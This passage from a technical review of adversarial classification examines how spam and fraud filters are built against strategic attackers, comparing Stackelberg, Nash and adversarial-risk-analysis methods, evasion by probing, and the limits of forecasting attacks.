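They are meant to forecast how well a set of features will work in the long run, before anyone pays to collect them. In a simulation with five made-up features, the one that was best at the start had an error rate of 4.8% when used alone, but this rose to 30% at the approximate equilibrium. Another feature's error rate rose only from 15.0% to 15.2%, which made it the better long-term choice.

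Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also applied the method to 5,850 loan applications from an online lender, where applicants might lie about their circumstances. Accuracy was 89.95% before any lying. It fell to about 61% if all lies were free, and to 72.28% if improving certain entries, such as the credit score, cost $500 per level. Prices between $300 and $600 gave similar results. Checking an entry makes lying about it more expensive, so the lender could use such a model to estimate what it would gain from a check. But the lies came from the model, not from borrowers. The 89.95% also depends partly on changes the researchers made to the data. They created many of the bad applications by taking ones the lender had removed from its site, cutting the stated income to a third and tripling the debt ratio.

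### When the designer moves first

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, find this order of moves odd because attackers don't normally reveal an attack before the designer has to build the filter. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues would reply that their designer has already chosen the features and is only adjusting the settings. In Brückner and Scheffer's game, the designer commits to a filter and the attacker responds with full knowledge of it. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) make this assumption more plausible in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, where they prove that if a designer can efficiently learn a filter from data, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently learn a close copy.

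In the two-feature example, if spammers can only disguise the spam word, the best filter to commit to flags messages with only the spam word and messages with neither kind of word. Disguising the word in a message without work words is then pointless, because the filter flags the result too. The filter accepts messages with both the spam word and work words, because spammers could get those through anyway by disguising the spam word, and flagging them would only add false alarms. It misses 10% of spam and flags 20% of legitimate mail, for an average error rate of 15%. The robust rule from the last section averages 17% against the same spammers.

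This filter is also more fragile. Suppose spammers can also add work words, a change the designer didn't list as possible. They can then get all their spam through with one change per message. Under the robust rule, most spam would need two changes, because the spammer would also have to disguise the spam word.

Brückner and Scheffer's real version uses a filter that scores each message with a list of weights, w. Write x for a message as a list of numbers and x′ for its altered version. In the simplest case, the sender minimises

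(score of x′) + (ρ/2) · (distance from x to x′)²

where ρ is the price of changing a message. The answer is x′ = x − w/ρ: the sender shifts the message directly against the filter's weights, and the score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A designer who knows ρ therefore knows how far the scores will fall, and can require spam in the training data to clear the threshold by a wider margin than legitimate mail has to. In the more elaborate version that did best in their tests, the simulated senders added about 15 words to each spam and deleted about 18 when changes were cheap. When changes were expensive, they added and deleted less than one word each.

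Legitimate senders can also alter their mail in this model. In *Prediction Games*, Brückner (2012) treats all senders, honest or not, as a single player, because they all want their mail delivered and don't compete with each other. He also assumes that this player treats each round as a separate game, because spammers rent networks of hijacked computers and want every campaign to make a profit.

For this filter to be the right choice, the designer has to know what the sender wants and what the sender loses by making each change, and has to trust the sender to minimise that loss. If several responses are equally good for the sender, the designer prepares for the one that harms the filter most.

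### When both sides move at once

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, study the case where neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. The solution is then a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is the best response to the other's.

Such a game may have no equilibrium with a fixed filter. In the earlier example, spammers can only disguise the spam word, at a cost of 1 against earnings of 3. If the filter always flags messages with neither kind of word, nobody disguises a message that contains only the spam word. Messages with neither kind are then twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam, so the designer should accept them, and then all these spammers use the disguise. A filter that decides at random can give an equilibrium. If it flags messages with neither kind two times in three, a disguised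 message earns 3 one time in three, which exactly covers its cost, so the spammers gain nothing by switching. If about one in eight of them uses the disguise, messages with neither kind are equally common in spam and legitimate mail, and the designer has no reason to change either.

Dritsoula and colleagues find the same pattern in a much more general game, where the designer can pick any filter. The designer has to randomise, and the attacker imitates normal behaviour, but only in the forms that benefit the attacker most. Brückner and colleagues avoid randomising by allowing only filters with smoothly adjustable weights and choosing cost functions that guarantee an equilibrium.

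They list four conditions under which it is rational to play the equilibrium:

- Both sides choose at the same time.
- Both know both cost functions and all the available choices.
- Both minimise their own costs.
- There is only one equilibrium.

The last condition matters because, if there are two equilibria, the designer may prepare for one while the sender plays the other, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. For one of their filters, Brückner and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if the sender's penalty for changing messages is large enough, or if the designer limits the filter's weights tightly enough. Kanzow found a flaw in the proof of an earlier uniqueness theorem, from Brückner and Scheffer's *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009).

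### Opponents who don't play the equilibrium

At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, but this doesn't limit the filter's errors. If the two sides' interests were exact opposites, a sender who departed from the equilibrium could only help the designer. In these games the interests conflict but aren't exact opposites, so a sender's mistake can hurt both. Brückner and Scheffer warned in 2011 that if the designer plays the Nash equilibrium and the sender doesn't, both may do arbitrarily badly. They advised against the Nash filter if any of its conditions fails, for instance because the sender can probe the filter first. Their Stackelberg filter allows for probing, but it still depends on the sender choosing what best serves the interests the designer assumed.

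Brückner and colleagues measured one such departure, a sender who changes nothing. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags, and has a maximum of 1. On mail from an email provider, an ordinary logistic regression filter scored 0.957 against this sender and its Nash version scored 0.924. When the sender played the equilibrium, the ordinary filter scored 0.912 and the Nash version 0.925. Preparing for the attack therefore lowered the score by 0.033 when the attack didn't come and raised it by 0.013 when it did. On a collection of mailing-list messages, the loss was 0.003 and the gain was 0.018. The equilibrium attack was again simulated, because they couldn't be certain that real spammers play that way.

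They also tested filters on real mail, with no simulated attacker. They trained the filters on 200 spams and 200 legitimate messages from the beginning of each of four collections, then tested them on later mail, split into 20 successive periods. In these 80 comparisons, the Nash version of logistic regression did significantly better than the ordinary one 59 times and significantly worse 5 times. The best Stackelberg filter had a similar record in the 2011 tests, with 57 wins and 5 losses, and performed about as well as the Nash filter.

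This is the best evidence in favour of the approach, because the spam didn't come from the model that built the filter. But the spammers in those archives were reacting to the filters of their time and never saw the ones under test. The results show that filters built this way stay accurate for longer as spam changes, but not how well they would do against spammers trying to beat them. The advantage also shrank with more training data, and computing the Nash filter took up to 150 times as long as training an ordinary one.

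### Where the attacker's prices come from

All these methods replace a guess about the attack with a guess about what the attacker gains and loses. Sometimes these gains and losses can be estimated. A lender can estimate what it costs to improve a credit record, and a network operator can estimate what a spammer loses by sending fewer emails. For spam filters, Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate from the data how much a sender loses by changing a message. They trained on older mail and looked for the value that gave the best results on the newest mail from before the test period. The choice of value made almost no difference on that mail, but it mattered much more on the later test mail. They concluded that the value is hard to estimate without labelled examples of the future mail or some other knowledge of the senders, and used fixed values in the remaining tests.

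A designer can also treat the price as uncertain and give it a probability distribution, as Bayesian methods do. Dalvi and colleagues left imprecise knowledge for later work, along with spammers who act against their own interests and filters that face several attackers at once. They wrote that people will always have to step in regularly, for example to add new features between rounds of the game, because attackers are resourceful and unpredictable.

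## Does allowing for uncertainty about the attacker solve the problem?

A designer who doesn't know what it costs a spammer to change a message may still have an opinion about which costs are plausible. In adversarial risk analysis, the designer expresses such opinions as a probability distribution over everything unknown about the attacker, works out what each plausible attacker would do, and uses the results to forecast the distribution of attacks. Neither side has to know the other's costs, gains or beliefs, so the method doesn't need the common knowledge assumption. In *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach* (2019), Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues applied the method to classifiers, starting from the 2004 model of Dalvi and colleagues.

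### Simulating many spammers

The filter receives a message x′, which may be an altered version of some original x. With λ again standing for the number of misses that one false alarm is worth, Naveiro and colleagues flag the message when

P(spam) · [sum over x of P(x → x′) · P(x | spam)] > λ · P(legit) · P(x′ | legit)

The sum covers every original x that a spammer could have turned into x′, including x′ itself. P(x | spam) is how common x was in old spam, which a naive Bayes filter can estimate from the archive. P(x → x′) is the designer's probability that a spammer who starts with x will send x′. The right-hand side is the same as in the plain rule, under the assumption that nobody alters legitimate mail.

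In the 2004 model, P(x → x′) was always 0 or 1, since the designer could calculate the spammer's best move. Here it can be anything in between, and the designer estimates it by simulation:

1. Draw one spammer from the designer's distributions. This fixes what the spammer gains from an accepted message, loses on a blocked one and pays for each change, and how likely the spammer thinks the filter is to flag each altered version.
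2. Work out which change on the list of possible attacks, including no change at all, has the highest expected utility for this spammer.
3. Repeat many times (1,000 in their later experiments). P(x → x′) is the share of simulated spammers whose best choice was to turn x into x′.

In the two-feature example from the earlier sections, 81% of old spam contains the spam word and no work words, and disguising the spam word is the only change the spammer can make. An accepted message earns the spammer 3 and a blocked one earns nothing. The designer thinks that disguising the word costs between 0 and 4, with every value equally likely. Half of the simulated spammers believe the filter never flags a disguised message, so they disguise the word whenever this costs less than 3, which is three times in four. The other half believe the filter flags two in three disguised messages. They expect a disguised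 message to earn 1 on average, so they disguise the word only when this costs less than 1, which is one time in four.

Overall, half of the simulated spammers disguise the word. A message with neither kind of word then has probability 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.495 in spam and 0.19 in legitimate mail, so the filter flags it, given equal priors and both kinds of error weighted equally. The mixture with π at 0.5 also gave 0.495, but there the designer had simply picked the share.

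### What the spammer expects

The spammer's beliefs are the hardest thing to put a distribution on. Whether a disguise is worth using depends on what the spammer expects the filter to do with it. That depends on what the spammer thinks the designer expects spammers to do, which depends on what the designer thinks about the spammer's beliefs, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues advise the designer to continue this reasoning until there is no more information to go on, then use a non-informative distribution, which favours no particular answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) links this to level-k thinking, a theory in which players differ in how many such steps they take.

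To judge how suspicious an altered message looks, the spam filter's designer adds up the probabilities of all the spam that could have produced it, then divides by that sum plus the probability of a legitimate message like it. The designer then scatters the simulated spammers' estimates of their chance of being caught around this figure, as widely as the designer likes. This shortcut assumes that spammers on average agree with the designer about which messages look suspicious.

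### The experiment with one added word

Naveiro and colleagues tested the filter on a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, recording only which of 54 words each email contained. In each of 100 runs, they split the emails at random, trained on three quarters and tested on the rest. A simulated spammer could add at most one word to each spam email in the test set. The table gives averages for the case where both kinds of error are equally bad. The figures for unaltered mail come from Ríos Insua and colleagues.

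| Filter and test mail | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain naive Bayes, unaltered spam | 0.886 | 19% | about 7% |
| Plain naive Bayes, one word added | 0.761 | 50% | about 7% |
| Adversarial risk analysis, one word added | 0.919 | 17.7% | 1.9% |

(Both papers print the plain filter's false alarm rate as 0.680. This must be a slip for 0.068, because a rate of 68% is impossible with an accuracy of 0.886.)

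One word was enough to get half the spam past the plain filter. The new filter missed less of the altered spam than the plain filter had missed before the attack, and it raised far fewer false alarms. False alarms fell because the new filter, like the 2004 one, accepted messages that looked like unaltered spam, so the benefit lasts only while spammers actually attack.

The designer in this test wasn't very uncertain. The distribution for the spammer's gain had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the cost of adding a word lay between 0.4 and 0.6. The simulated spammer's actual values were 5 and 0.5, exactly in the middle. Naveiro and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the spammer's beliefs about being flagged differed from those the designer had assumed. Accuracy stayed above 0.89 however large the differences were when they drew the beliefs from a distribution of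 the same shape as the designer's, and above 0.87 when they added evenly spread errors instead.

They also compared the filter with a game-theoretic one that assumes a single fixed value for each of the spammer's beliefs. The two did about equally well when the beliefs were close to the assumed values, and the filter that allowed for uncertainty did better when they were not. Allowing for too much uncertainty made the filter somewhat less accurate against a spammer who behaved as expected.

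This is good evidence that the method tolerates mistakes about a spammer's beliefs. But those beliefs only affect which word the spammer adds, or whether he adds one at all. In every run, the spammer added at most one of the same 54 words, all of which the designer had listed.

In another experiment, the spammer adds up to two words. On two further email collections, the plain filter missed all the spam, while the new one missed 30.5% in Enron-Spam and 5.7% in Ling-Spam. The experiment was meant to show that the calculation is still feasible with more possible attacks. It doesn't test a wrong list of attacks, since Naveiro and colleagues don't report how a filter built for one added word performs against a spammer who adds two.

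### Larger problems and other classifiers

Accounting for every possible attack is hard to compute. If spammers can add or remove any of 54 words, each message has about 18 quadrillion possible altered versions. Assuming the spammer adds only one or two words keeps the list short. Naveiro and colleagues also save time by checking only a random sample of the possible originals. Checking half of them lowered accuracy in the one-word test from 0.919 to 0.905 and typically made the filter twice as fast.

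Their method also needs a generative classifier. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues remove this restriction in *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (2024) by estimating what the message looked like before the attack. When a message arrives, a program draws possible originals, simulates what an attacker whose interests are uncertain would do to each, and keeps those whose altered version is close to the message received. Any kind of classifier can then judge the originals. For large problems, they run the simulation during training to avoid delaying each incoming message. However, the method can only undo changes that somebody has programmed into the simulation.

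### Bayesian games

Game theorists handle unknown interests with Bayesian games, in which the designer has a probability distribution over the attacker's possible gains and losses and looks for an equilibrium given that distribution. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) does this for programs that predict a number instead of a class, and gives conditions under which there is exactly one equilibrium. Ríos Insua and colleagues object that such games still assume common knowledge. The two sides no longer have to know each other's interests, but they do have to share a distribution over possible interests and know that they share it.

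Roussillon and Loiseau, in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021), divide attackers into types. The designer knows what each type gains and loses, but not which type is behind a given attack. Suppose a bank flags transaction v with probability d(v). A fraudster of type i gains gᵢ(v) if the transaction goes through and loses lᵢ(v) if the bank flags it, so the expected return is

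gᵢ(v) − d(v) · [gᵢ(v) + lᵢ(v)]

To keep this return at or below some limit Gᵢ, the bank needs

d(v) ≥ [gᵢ(v) − Gᵢ] / [gᵢ(v) + lᵢ(v)]

For each transaction, the best filter uses the lowest probability of flagging it that satisfies this condition for every type. The bank only has to choose one limit per type, weighing the fraud it tolerates against the cost of false alarms. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that a program can find good limits from labelled data without estimating how common each kind of legitimate transaction is.

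They illustrated the result with 284,807 card payments, replacing the recorded frauds with one idealised type of fraudster, who gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and loses nothing if caught. The filter flagged €700 payments about nine times in ten when blocking a genuine payment cost the bank 0.6% of its amount, and about one time in ten when it cost 7.4%. By the formula, the fraudster can expect at most about €70 per attempt in the first case and €630 in the second.

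The limit holds for every payment the fraudster could make, so the bank doesn't have to predict which one it will be, an advantage over forecasting particular attacks. But the bank still has to predict what fraudsters want. With this one type, the filter never flags payments smaller than the limit. A thief who spends one euro to check that a stolen card works, and plans to sell the card number afterwards, gains something the formula doesn't count and gets through every time. A designer who thought of such thieves could deal with them by adding a type. Roussillon and Loiseau's model can also include attackers who follow a fixed routine regardless of payoff, but not ones whose routine keeps changing.

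### Where the distributions come from

If there are no data on attackers, a designer can ask people to judge what attackers will do. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, tested whether adversarial risk analysis makes such judgements more accurate. In April 2019 they asked 96 participants how likely three events were in the next 30 days: Theresa May calling an election, the head of Coca-Cola announcing a marijuana-based drink, and Rafael Nadal playing in a hard-court tournament. The participants first gave each probability directly. They then estimated the minimum chance of success the person would need in order to act, and the actual chance of success. If the second estimate is higher than the first, the person should act, so the combined forecast rises above 50%, by an amount that depends on how well the participant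 knows the subject.

About 30% of the direct forecasts contradicted the participant's own later answers. Forecasts calculated from those answers were more accurate on average when the formula allowed for uncertainty, but less accurate than the direct forecasts when it gave only 0% or 100%. Part of the improvement came from pulling badly informed forecasts towards 50%, and about half of the calculated forecasts still scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have. Security specialists might do better with attackers they know, but their task would be harder in one respect, because the participants were given a single action to judge and didn't have to think of the possible actions themselves.

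The other source is past attacks. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, try to infer the attacker's knowledge, abilities and goals from observed attacks. They prove that this is impossible without further information for linear models, which add up weighted features as many spam filters do. For any observed attack and any values of two of these properties, some value of the third makes that attack the best choice. The same altered message could come from a spammer who finds long words hard to use or from one who is mistaken about the filter's weights.

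In experiments by Choi and colleagues, the inferred attackers reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly, even where the inferred properties were further from the truth than the initial guess. When the attacker's knowledge was unknown, defences built on the inferred attacker gave 89% to 100% of the improvement possible with perfect information, though in most cases that improvement was small. A designer can apparently be wrong about why attackers do something and still prepare well for it. However, Choi and colleagues assume that the designer already knows the general form of the attacker's problem and only has to estimate its numerical values.

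Some other kinds of defence also average over opponents that the defender has been able to describe. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), a network's defender samples many beliefs that an intruder might have about where the protections are, computes the intruder's best route for each, and places the protections to make the average intruder fail. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applies adversarial risk analysis to a convoy that must choose a route without knowing which type of opponent it faces, and finds that the analysis helps.

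### Attacks with zero probability

Bayes' rule says how a designer should revise the probability of a hypothesis H about the attackers after seeing data D:

P(H | D) = P(H) · P(D | H) / P(D)

An attack that the designer left off the list has a prior probability of zero, so by Bayes' rule its posterior probability is also zero, whatever the data are.

The designer may even become more confident in the wrong answer. In the two-feature example, suppose the designer assigns a probability of one half to spammers disguising every spam word and one half to their changing nothing. In fact, they disguise every spam word and also add work words to every message. The designer labels a random sample of incoming mail, and all the spam in it contains only work words. Such messages make up 10% of spam if spammers only disguise spam words and 1% if they change nothing, so each one multiplies the odds in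 favour of the disguise hypothesis by ten. After three of them, the designer is 99.9% sure of it. The best filter for disguised spam flags only messages with neither kind of word, so it catches none of the spam now arriving.

Cromwell's rule, a standard piece of Bayesian advice, is to give zero probability only to what is logically impossible. The designer can follow it by reserving 1%, say, for a catch-all hypothesis that spammers are doing something not on the list. But "something else" doesn't imply any particular P(D | H) for a message, so the designer has to make one up. If it is 0.25 for each of the four kinds of message, every spam with only work words multiplies the odds of the catch-all against the disguise by 2.5. After five such messages the catch-all is about twice as probable as the disguise, and after ten it is nearly 200 times as probable.

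The designer then knows that the list is incomplete, which is useful, but the filter still doesn't catch the spam, and with only these two features it can't without also blocking most legitimate mail. The designer needs a new feature, which Bayes' rule doesn't supply.

One way to widen the priors is to spread out the distributions already in the model. This allows for more unusual costs and beliefs but not for new attacks, and it can backfire. If the designer in the simulation example lets the cost of a disguise range from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 4, only 2% of the simulated spammers use the disguise, and the filter stops flagging disguised messages. By claiming to know less about the spammer's costs, the designer has in effect predicted that hardly anybody will attack.

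The other option is to spread some probability over more attacks. Naveiro and colleagues suggest something like this for short simulations, in which a possible attack may never come up by chance. They add one to the count of every listed attack. If a message contains 10 of the 54 words, the spammer can add any one of the other 44 or do nothing, so an addition that none of 1,000 simulated spammers chose gets a probability of 1/1,045 instead of zero. This works well for 45 attacks. If the list contained every combination of the 54 words, the added counts would far outnumber the 1,000 simulated choices, and the distribution over whole messages would again be nearly uniform, with the weaknesses described earlier. Even that list would leave out anything a spammer can do without changing those words.

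Model checking lets the designer test a model without having to think of an alternative. The designer uses the fitted model to generate artificial spam, compares it with real spam, and looks for differences too large to be chance. If spammers only disguised the word, ten spam messages in a row with nothing but work words would turn up about once in ten billion samples, so the model fails the check at once. The sample has to be random, because user complaints cover only the spam that got past the filter, and with this filter all of that would contain only work words even if the model were correct. Checking also needs people to label the mail, and it can detect a new attack only after it has begun. Somebody then has to read the messages, work out what the spammers are doing and add it to the list.

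## Why can an attacker step outside the model?

Whether a designer guesses the attack distribution, calculates it from the spammers' interests or simulates a thousand spammers, some attacks stay off the list. If attackers picked their attacks at random, the omissions would rarely matter. The argument that attackers will end up using exactly those attacks has three premises:

1. The attack model gives a substantial probability to only some of the possible attacks.
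2. Attackers choose their inputs after the designer has fixed the classifier, and they can learn about it first.
3. At least one input that the classifier accepts still does the attacker's work, at a cost the attacker can bear.

Together, these premises imply that the classifier accepts at least one attack that was unlikely under the model, and that attackers have both a reason and an opportunity to find it. Each premise holds for some classifiers and attackers but not for others.

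### Covering everything thinly

Designers leave attacks out partly to keep the work manageable. Gallego and colleagues, for example, consider only "reasonable" originals that an attacker might have altered. Biggio and colleagues think nobody can predict how many attacks, or what kinds, a classifier will face. They offer only general guidelines for simulating attacks, because the details depend on the application.

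A designer might answer that a uniform distribution leaves nothing out. But probabilities add up to one, so covering every input means giving each of them very little. The likelihood ratio test shows how far the total can stretch. The filter flags a message x only if

P(x | spam) > λ · [P(legit) / P(spam)] · P(x | legit)

Now add up both sides over all the messages that the filter flags. The left side can't exceed 1, and the sum of P(x | legit) on the right is the false alarm rate, so

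false alarm rate < P(spam) / [λ · P(legit)]

If half of all mail is spam and one false alarm is as bad as nine misses, the filter's false alarm rate stays below 1/9, or about 11%, whatever attack distribution the designer picks. The filter therefore accepts the kinds of message that make up at least 8/9 of legitimate mail. Users want this, but it also lets spam through if its features match those of ordinary mail.

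A classifier's accept region is the set of all inputs it would label legitimate. The predicted miss rate is the total probability that the model gives to malicious inputs in that region. If a designer predicts that a filter will miss 5% of spam, all the spam it could accept has a combined probability of 5% under the model. Spammers who get everything through are sending only messages from that 5%.

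Huang and colleagues note that security is often compared to chess. A chess player can list the opponent's legal moves, but a classifier's designer can list an attacker's options only where something limits them as strictly as the rules of chess do, and few rules limit what a spammer can put in an email.

### Attackers go second

Cryptographers have long assumed that "the enemy knows the system", a maxim that *Gaming Security by Obscurity* traces to Claude Shannon. Knowing the system does little to help an attacker break a good cipher, because the cipher's security depends only on a secret key. A spam filter has no such key, since it must accept mail from strangers who share no secret with the recipient.

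Attackers vary in how much they know. Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume that attackers know the learning algorithm, and to be wary of relying on secret features. They find it more reasonable to expect the training data to stay private, and warn that assuming the attacker knows everything may be too pessimistic. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) also notes that attackers may struggle to get the training data or the finished classifier, but to be safe it assumes they know the classifier exactly.

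Attackers who lack this knowledge can sometimes acquire it by testing. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies an attacker who has one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and who can test any other. The attacker needs to find an accepted message that is almost as good as the one originally intended, which doesn't require reconstructing the filter. For filters that add up word weights, Lowd and Meek prove that the number of tests needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. If all words are equally hard to change, the attacker can always find an accepted message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

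They tried this on naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters trained on their Hotmail collection. In more than half of the successful runs, the cost was within 17% of the lowest possible, and it never exceeded that minimum by more than 50%. But the typical number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, the simulated attacker failed at the outset because it could change only words in the body of the email.

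Lowd and Meek also describe classifiers for which the search is infeasible. If a filter accepts only two messages, an attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of possibilities. Such a filter would be useless for email, though. Huang and colleagues extended the feasibility result to a wider family of classifiers, and found that the attacker can succeed without locating the whole boundary. They add that real attackers have a harder task because they must test real emails instead of arbitrary lists of features, but an easier one because they can stop at the first accepted message that is close enough to the one they wanted to send.

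An attacker can also reason like the Bayesian designer of the last section. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes an attacker who assigns probabilities to several guesses about which model is in use, then revises those probabilities after seeing the model's outputs. The designer has to wait for attacks to learn about the attackers, but an attacker with access to the classifier can test it at any time.

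Attackers may even react to the forecast itself. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to treating terrorist attacks like earthquakes or equipment failures, whose probabilities don't depend on what anybody predicts. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. Terrorists who know the ranking avoid the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. They choose the middle one, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen, whatever order the experts put them in.

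Keeping the forecast secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can either reduce the deaths from one of the plans to 100,000 or reduce the deaths from both to 200,000. The terrorists should choose B, so the defender protects only against B. But if they can find out beforehand whether B would work, they will switch to A 40% of the time. Protecting against B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000. The defender's probabilities were right given what the defender knew, but the terrorists acted on information they gained later.

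The premise is weakest where attackers get few tries or the classifier changes often. An impostor at a guarded door can't present thousands of fake fingers to the fingerprint reader. Lowd and Meek leave open whether what an attacker learns about a spam filter is still useful after the filter is retrained. But an attacker can step outside the model without knowing anything about the classifier. A spammer who changes tactics to beat one provider's filter may well send the same new spam to other providers' users.

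### Attacks that still pay

An accepted message is worth sending only if it still does its job. A spammer who starts with message x needs some x′ in the accept region for which

gain from an accepted message > W(x, x′)

where W is again the cost of the changes, including any loss of effectiveness. Lowd and Meek imagine a spammer with one ideal sales pitch. Every change weakens it, and removing the product's name does more damage than removing most other words. A card thief can likewise attract less attention by skipping some purchases, but then steals less.

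In the two-feature example, the robust filter accepts only messages that contain work words and no spam word. Suppose again that an accepted message earns the spammer 3 and that disguising the spam word costs 1. Most old spam (81%) contains the spam word and no work words, so the spammer has to disguise the spam word and add work words. If adding work words costs 1, the two changes together cost 2, and all the spam gets through at a profit. If adding them costs 2.5, the two changes cost 3.5, more than the message earns. Spammers then give up on that 81%, and only the other 19%, which needs at most one change, gets through.

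The filter has the same gap in both cases, but in the second case most spammers can't profit from using it. Someone who earns 30 from an accepted message would still pay 3.5 to use it, so a designer who has made ordinary spam unprofitable may still face a fraudster who is after one valuable victim.

An attacker cannot make some changes at all. Huang and colleagues point out that a sender fully controls an email's text, partly controls its route and arrival time, and has no control over the information that mail servers add along the way. Other changes defeat the purpose of the attack, such as shuffling the bytes of a malicious packet so that it no longer works. A password check is the extreme case, because it accepts only one string, and an attacker who knows exactly how the check works still has to produce that string.

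Information about the defences can also deter attackers. If the terrorists in Brown and Cox's example can find out in advance whether each of the two plans would work, they learn 28% of the time (0.7 × 0.4) that neither would, in which case they have no reason to attack.

The premise is usually true for filters that count words. A spammer can add a few dozen innocent words to the bottom of an email with very little effort, and the reader can ignore them.

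### What a wrong forecast costs

If an attack outside the model does arrive, the damage depends partly on how far the real attacks are from the predicted ones. Write m for the distribution of malicious inputs that the designer assumed, including unaltered ones, and r for the real distribution. A standard measure of the gap is the total variation distance, which Devroye and Györfi (2002), in *Nonparametric density estimation*, define as

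d(m, r) = the largest value of |m(A) − r(A)| over all sets of inputs A

Here m(A) is the probability that an input drawn from m falls in the set A. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. When there are finitely many possible inputs, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each input.

A rule's miss rate is the probability that a malicious input falls in its accept region. Because the accept region is one of the sets A in the definition, the miss rates of any fixed rule under the assumed and the real attacks differ by at most d(m, r).

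A second bound compares the designer's rule with the one that a perfect forecast would have produced. Let f be the best rule for m and g the best rule for r. Write err_m and err_r for the overall error rate when malicious inputs follow m or r. Legitimate inputs stay the same, so only the misses change, and malicious inputs make up a share P(malicious) of the total. This gives three inequalities:

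- err_r(f) ≤ err_m(f) + P(malicious) · d(m, r)
- err_m(f) ≤ err_m(g), because f is the best rule for m
- err_m(g) ≤ err_r(g) + P(malicious) · d(m, r)

Putting them together gives

err_r(f) − err_r(g) ≤ 2 · P(malicious) · d(m, r)

The factor of 2 is there because a wrong forecast can make f look better than it is and g look worse.

The bounds are useful when the forecast is nearly right. Suppose the designer of the two-feature filter assumes that spammers disguise half of their spam, but they actually disguise 60%. The distance is 0.09, so the miss rate can be at most nine percentage points above the predicted 5.5%. With equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, the overall error rate can be at most nine points above the lowest possible. The actual differences are much smaller, at 0.9 and 0.2 points, because most of the change is in messages that the filter flags anyway.

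When m and r barely overlap, the distance is close to 1, and the first bound allows the miss rate to be almost anything between 0 and 100%. The second allows an excess error of nearly 2 · P(malicious), which is worse than switching the classifier off, since accepting everything produces an error rate of exactly P(malicious). Once the distance passes one half, the second bound no longer guarantees that the classifier is better than having no classifier.

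Successful attacks tend to be in this range. If every real attack gets through, the miss rate is 1 under r and the designer's predicted rate under m, so the distance is at least 1 minus the predicted rate. For a filter predicted to miss 5% of spam, any attack that always succeeds is at a distance of at least 0.95. As the predicted miss rate falls, this minimum distance rises, and the bounds guarantee less about an attack that beats the filter.

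### Spam that looks like work mail

In the last section's version of the two-feature example, the spammers disguised the spam word and added work words, so all their spam contained only work words. The mixture with π at 0.5 gave such messages a probability of 0.055, so the distance between this attack and the mixture is 0.945. The robust filter accepts all these messages, so its miss rate rises from the predicted 5.5% to 100%, an increase equal to that distance. False alarms stay at 24%.

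The table compares the possible filters when spam and legitimate mail are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad.

| Filter | Spam missed | Legitimate mail flagged | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Plain rule | 100% | 5% | 52.5% |
| Robust rule, π = 0.5 | 100% | 24% | 62% |
| Best rule for this attack | 0% | 76% | 38% |

The robust rule does worst because it still blocks legitimate messages that look like disguised spam, although nobody sends that kind of spam any more. The best rule for this attack flags messages with only work words and accepts everything else, but no user would tolerate so many false alarms. If a false alarm is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a miss, even a designer with a perfect forecast should let this spam through.

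Only part of the robust rule's error therefore comes from the wrong forecast. With equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, the lowest average error that any rule can reach is

[1 − d(legitimate mail, real attack)] / 2

The distance between legitimate mail and this attack is 0.24, which gives 38%. Of the robust rule's 62%, the wrong forecast accounts for 24 points, and the other 38 points would remain even if the designer had known exactly what the spammers would do. The second bound allowed an excess of up to 94.5 points, so it was correct but of no practical use.

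A uniform attack distribution doesn't help here, because it gives messages with only work words a probability of at most 0.25, compared with 0.76 in legitimate mail. To stop the attack, the designer would have to predict it and expect it to make up more than about 76% of spam.

The remedy is to measure something other than words. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of this spam and only 2% of legitimate mail links to a website registered in the past week, regardless of the words in the message. A filter that flags messages with only work words if they also contain such a link catches 60% of the spam and blocks about 1.5% of legitimate mail. The average error falls to about 21%. Spammers may respond by using older websites, so a new feature is most useful if it is hard for them to change. Biggio and colleagues recommend looking for such features, and give the example of biometric systems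 that take extra measurements to check whether a finger or face is alive.

### Five kinds of unmodelled attack

Huang and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker influences the training data, what kind of harm results and how specific the target is. A designer also needs to know which part of the attack model was wrong, since that determines what to repair.

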